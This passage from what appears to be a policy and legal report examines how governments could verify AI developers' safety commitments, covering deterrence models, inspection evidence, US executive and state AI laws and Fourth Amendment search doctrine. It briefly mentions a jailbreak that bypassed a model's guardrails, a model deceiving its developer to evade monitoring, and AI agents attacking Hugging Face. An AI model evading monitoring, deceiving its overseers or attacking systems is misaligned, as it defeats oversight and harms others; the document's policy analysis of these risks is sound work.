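*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *δ* is the weight that states give to the next period, *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once armed, and *V* is what it would get as punishment. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which follows if the new weapons appear or monitors detect a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. This is the deterrence condition with a lost reward in place of a fine, and it sets a minimum level of monitoring.

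The second requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a state's defences are weak. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. The arming state expects this and refuses the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring can support a deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only compliance, some deal would always be possible, and its monitoring would never have to be perfect.

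Their clearest example is Iraq before the 2003 war. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding weapons programmes. But the same office also protected Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed these visits although it had no such weapons left, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A refusal in an AI audit is similarly ambiguous evidence, so Brundage and colleagues' advice to count a refusal against a developer is sound only if auditors examine whether the refusal was justified.

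Better-designed inspections can also reduce the conflict. Early in the talks on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. Its later plan opened one production plant and used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

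Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three groups of cases, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the arming resulted from fear of inspection. Other causes matter too. In a 2026 book described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreement between adversaries possible.

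The analogy with a regulator and a company fits voluntary agreements best, because a company can withdraw from them. Suppose a developer will accept monitoring only up to a detection chance of 0.2 per release. If the penalty is $1.2 billion, the minimum detection chance is 0.25, which the developer would reject. If the penalty is $1.6 billion, the minimum falls to about 0.19, which leaves a narrow workable range. The analogy also holds where the government has other dealings with the company, such as buying its models or objecting to their political answers, and could use what it learns from monitoring as leverage.

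Secrecy is a weaker obstacle to inspections under a statute than to inspections between rival states. A company can't lawfully turn inspectors away as a sovereign state can, though it might go to court, move work abroad or keep fewer written records. Its competitors, not the regulator, would usually profit most from its secrets. A court can also punish an official who misuses a company's information, which makes the government's promises more believable. Rival states mostly lack such a safeguard.

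### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Both games predict that inspections change behaviour, but neither can be used to estimate by how much. There are no comparable experiments on AI developers, so the best evidence comes from older industries.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the comparison group. These estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could be as small as 2%. The researchers found no evidence that the inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

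Levine (2012), in congressional testimony under the same title, says that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. He says the team used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even if the workplace is no more dangerous. A regulator that counts AI incidents would face the same problem, since a developer's total might rise after an audit only because its staff had started writing incidents down.

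The study is good evidence that an inspection improves the inspected workplace. It is weaker evidence for the deterrence condition because, as Levine points out, the method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. Some firms may also have improved because an inspector told them about a hazard they hadn't noticed.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later found a similar result for randomly assigned federal inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. An analysis from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argues that there is no evidence that more inspections or larger fines would make the federal agency significantly more effective. The randomised studies are evidence against the claim about inspections, at least for the workplaces inspected,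 but they don't test larger fines.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with extra inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the additional visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

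Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits were poorly targeted, because they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. They used the experiment to estimate a statistical model of the regulator's choices. When officials used their own judgment, they visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from the model, not directly from the experiment. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

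The results from Gujarat and California are compatible. The Californian study compared randomly inspected workplaces with eligible ones that the agency hadn't chosen, while the Gujarat study added visits to those that officials were already making, often to the worst plants. An extra random inspection is probably most useful where officials have little idea which sites to inspect.

The discretion that made inspectors effective in Gujarat is also one of the five measures of intrusion, since it gives inspectors power over a company. In AI, however, only a dozen or so companies have published safety frameworks, so a regulator could visit all of them every year without having to choose among them. Its discretion would lie mostly in which models, logs and employees to examine.

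Targeting also depends on honest information. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that a regulator who targets workplaces by injury rate alone finds many that comply fully and misses some whose rates are low because of inaccurate reporting. If a government sent its inspectors to the AI developers that reported the most incidents, it would penalise them for being honest. A better rule would make a fixed share of checks random and let officials choose the rest, provided they justified each choice in writing. The random checks would also reveal problems that the officials' choices missed.

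### From light checks to deep ones

A regulator can also use the result of a light check to decide whether to do a deep one. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the underlying idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a pyramid of enforcement with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil and criminal penalties, and finally the loss of a licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down if it does. Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works for most companies, partly because the companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

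Their pyramid concerns sanctions, but the same reasoning applies to the depth of inspection. Suppose a verifier makes a shallow check of every release and a deep check only if the shallow one raises suspicion. A breach then leads to a penalty with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, just above our threshold of 0.25. If shallow checks wrongly raise suspicion about 5% of compliant releases, a compliant developer undergoes a deep check on one release in 20. It therefore keeps more privacy than under a purely random scheme, where it would undergo a deep check on more than a quarter of its releases.

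Escalation is weak against a developer who can reliably fool the shallow check, because that developer never faces the deep one. Deep checks on a random 10% of releases would help, but they would catch such a breach only 9% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 billion to deter it. Escalation therefore suits breaches that leave some trace in routine records, such as late tests or missing approvals. For breaches that leave no trace there, such as an undisclosed model, the verifier still needs frequent deep checks or a much larger penalty.

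### Where deterrence fails

Ayres and Braithwaite's approach gives a company a chance to correct its first failure. That is reasonable for a late report, but no later penalty can recover stolen model weights or undo a large cyberattack. The deterrence condition compares the penalty with the developer's gain and leaves out the size of the harm, so a developer may correctly judge that it would gain from a breach even when the breach would be disastrous for everyone else. A developer that breaks its promise by mistake doesn't weigh the penalty against the gain.

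Timing also matters. Three annual audits may have a 69% chance of finding a fault, but if the harm comes soon after the first audit, the chance of finding the fault in time is only 32%. For irreversible harms, the verifier should check before every dangerous step, for example by confirming the test results before each release.

False alarms are a separate problem. If inspections wrongly find a breach at a compliant developer with probability *f*, compliance no longer guarantees safety from the penalty, and the condition becomes

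*p* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* > *g*

With our original penalty and gain, a deep check with a 5% false-alarm rate must cover 29% of releases to deter breaches, compared with 28% if there were no false alarms. A shallow check with a 10% false-alarm rate can't deter them at any frequency, because its 30% chance of catching a breach is only 20 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. Coe and Vaynman similarly conclude that, in arms control, a modest rate of false alarms makes little difference but a high one makes deals harder to sustain. If one release in 18 involves a breach, almost half of the deep check's alarms will be false, so the regulator should confirm a finding before it punishes anyone.

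Penalties deter only up to the amount a company can lose. If a start-up has $200 million in total, a $1.2 billion fine deters it no more than a $200 million fine would, and a $300 million gain from breaking its commitment would outweigh either, even if detection were certain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court orders. According to the same paper, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for some harms caused by many AI systems interacting, because it is hard to establish whose system caused what. A rich developer may therefore expect to pay nothing for such a harm. A fine for breaking the commitment itself avoids that problem, since the government has to prove only the breach. For a start-up that can't pay, the government would need a different sanction, such as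 barring the release.

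## Federal testing and state reporting laws in the United States

A penalty deters a developer only if officials can find the breach, and no federal law written for AI lets them inspect a frontier developer. The federal government tests models that companies supply by agreement, but it gets few of their internal records. California requires developers to submit written reports but not models, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

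### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, not a model's biological knowledge or hidden objectives.

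The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. They develop classified benchmarks for cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

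The period lasts at most 30 days and ends before the first limited release, not the public one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), called the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other pre-release work. He said the 30 days are calendar days. That makes about 21 working days, just over the 20 that SecureBio's disclosure standard describes as often necessary for an independent evaluation.

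Access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A strict limit on use could stop testers from passing what they learn to officials who buy from the company or are in a dispute with it. But the order doesn't specify the limits, and its closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results.

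Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one by this order anyway, because he invoked no statute that would support it. The disclaimer applies only to the section on model testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls.

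Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The test questions have to stay secret, but the government could publish the threshold that determines which models are covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long stated which encryption strengths they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

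### The agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing models before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that these three companies will supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards so CAISI can look for capabilities that matter to national security.

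Such access is useful for checking claims about danger thresholds, but a government would also need records to check the developer's own testing or committee reviews.

The public learns little from the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

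On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, this position reflects commercial interest as well as safety concern, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 without an export licence, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

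Fable was a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that bypassed these guardrails and gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that similar ones worked on other public models.

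The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and reads the reply without seeing the weights or code. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release.

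The government's best answer is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules don't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the letter's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

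According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. SecurityBrief reports that Anthropic also offered designated government partners earlier access to its models, and staff and computing power for joint research. So within three weeks of a compulsory order, Anthropic had offered the government much of the cooperation that the executive order had described as voluntary.

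### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government cited any legal authority for the request, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

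OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners on 26 June and had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but did object to "the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

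### Security review or licensing?

The government had a serious security case. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected partners because of the harm it could do to other people's computers. If a jailbreak gave Fable the same capabilities, the reason for restricting Mythos applied to Fable too. Officials also worried that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could do lasting damage long before Congress passed a law. Governments already control the export of lasers and avionics, which, like these models, have both civilian and military uses. Even De Mooy, who objects to the secrecy, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle.

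The evidence for the decision was weak. The dispute depended on how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do with other public models, which a test could have measured. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision for lacking a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Security concerns also explain a control on hostile intelligence services better than one that covered Anthropic employees who were citizens of allied countries.

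Dean Ball, a former White House official, argues in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the administration had created an involuntary licensing system. Ball is affiliated with OpenAI, whose model was under restriction when the essay appeared on 26 June, though he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views. He accepts that the security concerns are legitimate but objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy it. Developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so each week of delay is expensive, and a company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it.

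Ball also predicted, wrongly, that the government would refuse every broad release until it had a safety standard. It cleared Fable four days later and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before it had finished its framework. But these approvals support his main point, because they also came without a known standard, and officials who can approve or refuse a release without giving reasons have a great deal of discretion, however often they approve. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what changes had satisfied Commerce.

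The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave developers another reason to be careful. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The administration was still fighting for the designation in federal court when the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* in August. The think tank concedes that the Fable restriction may have been legitimate but sees it as an implicit threat to every other developer.

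We can't tell from two cases how much pressure other companies feel. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to CAISI testing two years earlier, so fear of export controls can't explain all the cooperation. Federal testing is legally voluntary, but since June a developer that refuses has had to consider that the government might restrict its model by other means.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This helps verifiers establish which promises applied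 on a given date.

With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers send some information confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, including large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones, so they can reach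 the officials who decide on a developer's export licences.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal might not have qualified.

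SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "trust but verify" approach in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was advocating a stronger federal law, but its description is closer to the text of SB 53. The law gives officials no right to enter a developer's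 offices, test its models or inspect its logs. The attorney general can subpoena documents under general state law, but first needs a reason to investigate.

The penalties are also small. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the deterrence condition, *p* × *d* × *F* therefore can't exceed $1 million for a single violation, even if detection is certain. The developer in our earlier example stood to gain $300 million by skipping its tests, so the fine would hardly affect its decision. Bad publicity might affect it more, particularly if the state proved in court that the company had ignored its own framework.

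The law's effect will depend largely on how California applies it. Singer and colleagues identify three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The level of detail matters most for verification, since nobody can check a vague commitment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, and left the state's technology department to recommend changes to the Legislature.

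On the first choice, computing power is easy to measure before training ends, but De Mooy points out that later training can add capabilities with little extra computing power, without crossing the threshold. On the third choice, the state needs staff who can tell a serious incident from a routine one. Singer and colleagues want the state to get fuller information on serious incidents and build more capacity for independent evaluation. Their team has close ties to the parties involved, as one member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

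### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; reports on new models | Safety framework; reports on new models |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
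| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for staff who work on risk | None of its own; general labour law applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Right to inspect models or premises | No | No |

New York's shorter deadline would give officials a better chance of limiting the damage from an incident, but the reports would be less complete, since a developer may not understand an incident after three days. New York's new office can write rules, so it has more freedom than California's officials to ask for details beyond those in the statute. Neither state's law authorises officials to enter a data centre, and a legislature would have to respect the constitutional limits on searches to grant that power.

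### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger investigative powers and can order a company to answer written questions and hand over internal records. It can also act against deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised a safety promise and secretly broke it might be liable, even though the promise was voluntary.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not yet known whether the inquiry will check particular safety commitments. If it does, the FTC could obtain the dated test records and staff messages that neither CAISI's agreements nor the state laws routinely provide. Such an inquiry can be highly intrusive, because the agency has wide discretion over what to request and can use the answers in an enforcement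 case.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The FTC also voted in July to seek comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal law and are therefore already pre-empted, or displaced, by it. An executive order of December 2025 had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

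Political pressure has had more effect. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

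The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would as introduced stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a different plan on 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Her version would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes.

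The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules would burden smaller companies most. Utah's Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the failed bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law at that point, so the state laws remain in effect for now.

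Under Trahan's version, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If Congress adopted New York's 72-hour deadline but no whistleblower protection, for example, California's law would be weaker on the deadline but stronger on whistleblower protection. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and developers might not know for years which duties applied to them.

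## When American regulators may search a business

A law that sent officials into a frontier developer's offices without its consent would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government and requires probable cause for a warrant. It protects companies as well as individuals. It doesn't restrict an auditor a company hires, unless the auditor is acting for the government. Most checks on safety commitments would be administrative searches, which are inspections to enforce regulation rather than investigate a crime. The Supreme Court has developed separate rules for these searches since 1967.

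### Inspectors and warrants

In 1967, the Supreme Court held that inspectors looking for code violations need a warrant if the occupant objects. It applied this rule to a home in *Camara v. Municipal Court* and to a commercial warehouse in *See v. City of Seattle*. Some early American courts had thought the Fourth Amendment covered only criminal investigations, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. The Supreme Court rejected that view. It accepted that a routine inspection is less hostile than a police search, but found it strange to protect people fully only when the police suspect them of a crime.

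An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. The inspector can show that a general, neutral plan selected the business, without evidence that the business has broken a rule. A law requiring inspections of a random 30% of AI releases, as in our earlier example, would provide such a plan. To single out one developer, an official could use specific evidence of a violation there. In either case, a judge reviews the reasons before anyone enters, which makes it harder to use an inspection to punish a company for something else.

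In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Court struck down part of a workplace safety law that let federal inspectors enter almost any business without a warrant. The inspectors had unlimited discretion over which businesses to visit and when. The Court expected most owners to consent, and thought inspectors could easily get a warrant for the rest. Three justices dissented, arguing that allowing warrants without probable cause diluted the constitutional requirement. They were right that such a warrant requires little, but it still prevents inspectors from choosing businesses without a reason.

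### The exception for closely regulated industries

The Court had already allowed warrantless inspections of liquor sellers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972. It reasoned that people who enter a closely regulated industry know officials will inspect them, so they can't expect much privacy in that business.

*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) extended the exception to mines. The mining law covered a single industry, set safety standards, and required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. If an owner refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the owner could contest the inspection. The Court also stopped requiring a long history of government supervision, because that would produce "absurd results" in which new and dangerous industries escaped inspection simply because they were new.

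*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about car junkyards, set three conditions for a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The law provides an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and it must limit the inspector's discretion.

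The *Burger* Court also accepted that a lawful inspection may turn up evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment therefore limits an inspector's discretion much more than it limits later use of what the inspector finds, so an AI law would need its own rules on passing information to other agencies. A 1978 case about fire investigations set one constitutional limit. Investigators who find probable cause to suspect arson, and want further access to gather evidence for a prosecution, must get a criminal warrant.

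Lower courts have since applied the exception to pharmacies, day-care centres and even jewellers, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). The Supreme Court has been stricter. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it considered an ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, with up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine for operators who refused. The Court rejected the city's argument that hotels were closely regulated. It said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards), and that adding hotels would let a narrow exception "swallow the rule". Hotels needed licences and paid special taxes, but so did many other businesses, and the Court found that nothing about running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

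Since the exception didn't apply, the hotels were entitled to precompliance review, which meant they could have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it. The Court expected few owners to ask for this review. Police who feared that a hotel would alter its register could guard the register until the review took place, or get a warrant without telling the hotel.

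### The looser test for subpoenas

With a subpoena, officials order a company to produce records instead of searching for them on its premises. Two older cases make subpoenas much easier to justify than inspections. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper company resisted a demand for records under a federal wage law. The Court did not require probable cause, only that the law authorised the investigation, that the records were relevant to it, and that the demand wasn't excessively broad.

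*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) is closer to verifying safety commitments. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court upheld the demand and set a test that agencies still rely on: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be definite enough, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may demand information merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law.

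A subpoena is less intrusive partly because the company's own staff find the records, so no official browses through unrelated files. The company can also challenge the demand before complying. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 explanation that a subpoenaed employer can question whether a demand is reasonable "before suffering any penalties".

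A statute doesn't have to spell out the opportunity to object. Liberty Justice Center (2026), in a Supreme Court brief that it later withdrew, describes a Texas law that let the state attorney general demand companies' records without giving them a way to object. A federal appeals court accepted the law in 2025, but only after the Texas Supreme Court had ruled that companies could seek a protective order under the state's ordinary court rules. A legislature writing an AI law could avoid years of litigation by including a way to object.

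### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

The government's best precedent is *Dewey*. If newness alone disqualified an industry from the exception, the most dangerous new technologies would be the hardest to inspect. *Patel* also treated risk as relevant, and frontier AI fits that criterion better than hotels do. OpenAI itself rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. A law with a high computing-power threshold would cover a handful of companies doing similar work, whereas the law in *Barlow's* covered nearly every employer in the country.

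The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes a broad exception, argues that an industry normally needs something like hundreds of years of close government control to qualify. That is hard to reconcile with *Dewey*, which treats the length of regulation as one factor among several. The Chamber also concedes in a footnote that gun dealers qualified without such a history because the need for oversight was so urgent.

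But developers have a good argument that existing regulation is too thin to justify searches without warrants. California and New York require them to publish frameworks and report incidents, but not to meet detailed operating standards, and the president's 2026 order on model testing expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. In *Barlow's*, the Court also refused to let a legislature regulate an industry and then use that regulation to justify searching it without warrants. If legislatures could do this, each new rule would weaken a company's right to object to the next one.

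An AI laboratory also holds much more private material than a mine or a junkyard, including staff messages, unpublished research and customers' conversations. When the Court approved warrantless inspections of gun dealers, it thought the threat to privacy was small. That conclusion would be hard to reach about an inspector with access to a developer's servers.

A court would therefore probably side with the developers today. Congress could improve the government's position by passing a law like the one in *Dewey*, with technical standards, a fixed schedule of inspections and a court hearing for any company that refuses entry. That law would still have to meet all three *Burger* conditions. The second would be a problem, because it's hard to explain why warrantless entry is necessary if an inspector can get an administrative warrant in a day without alerting the company.

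### Trackers on lobster boats

The older cases mostly concern visits of limited length, but *Thompson v. Wilson* concerned continuous monitoring. Maine requires the roughly 1,200 lobstermen who hold federal permits to carry GPS trackers, which report a boat's position every minute, even on personal trips. When the boat is docked, the tracker reports only every six hours according to Reason, but still every minute according to a brief by the Cato Institute (2026) and a small-business group. Frank Thompson, a fifth-generation lobsterman, objected that the data would reveal the fishing spots that give him an advantage over competitors.

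The federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled against him in November 2025. It treated lobster fishing as closely regulated and found that the rule met the *Burger* conditions. As the Cato Institute describes the ruling, the judges read the second condition as requiring only that warrantless searches in general be necessary. The method chosen "need only reasonably serve" the government's interest. On that reading, a regulator who could justify occasional warrantless visits might also be able to justify constant video.

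The brief, which supports Thompson, points out that police with a warrant can track someone by GPS for at most 45 days under federal rules, or 60 under Maine's. The lobster rule has no time limit. This is a good objection under *Burger*'s third condition, because a time limit is part of the protection a warrant gives. But the comparison isn't exact, since police track a suspect to solve one crime, whereas a regulator managing a fishery needs data for as long as people fish there. The First Circuit also thought direct comparisons with criminal cases were inadequate.

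The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. Maine can keep the trackers, but the refusal sets no national precedent. The First Circuit's ruling doesn't bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The Cato Institute also argued that forcing someone to install and power a government device is a seizure of property, separate from any search, and that the First Circuit never considered this. A developer could make the same argument against a law requiring monitoring hardware in its data centres. The argument would be weaker against a feed of software logs because the company would not have to attach anything to its machines.

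### Trip records from chauffeurs

Wheely, a chauffeur service founded in London, is fighting a New York City rule on trip records. Giannotti (2026), in *Privacy ‘an asymmetrical risk’ for the rich*, reports that operators must send the city a monthly record of every trip, including exact times and pickup and drop-off points to within three feet. The city collects the records to detect tired drivers and investigate complaints, and keeps them indefinitely.

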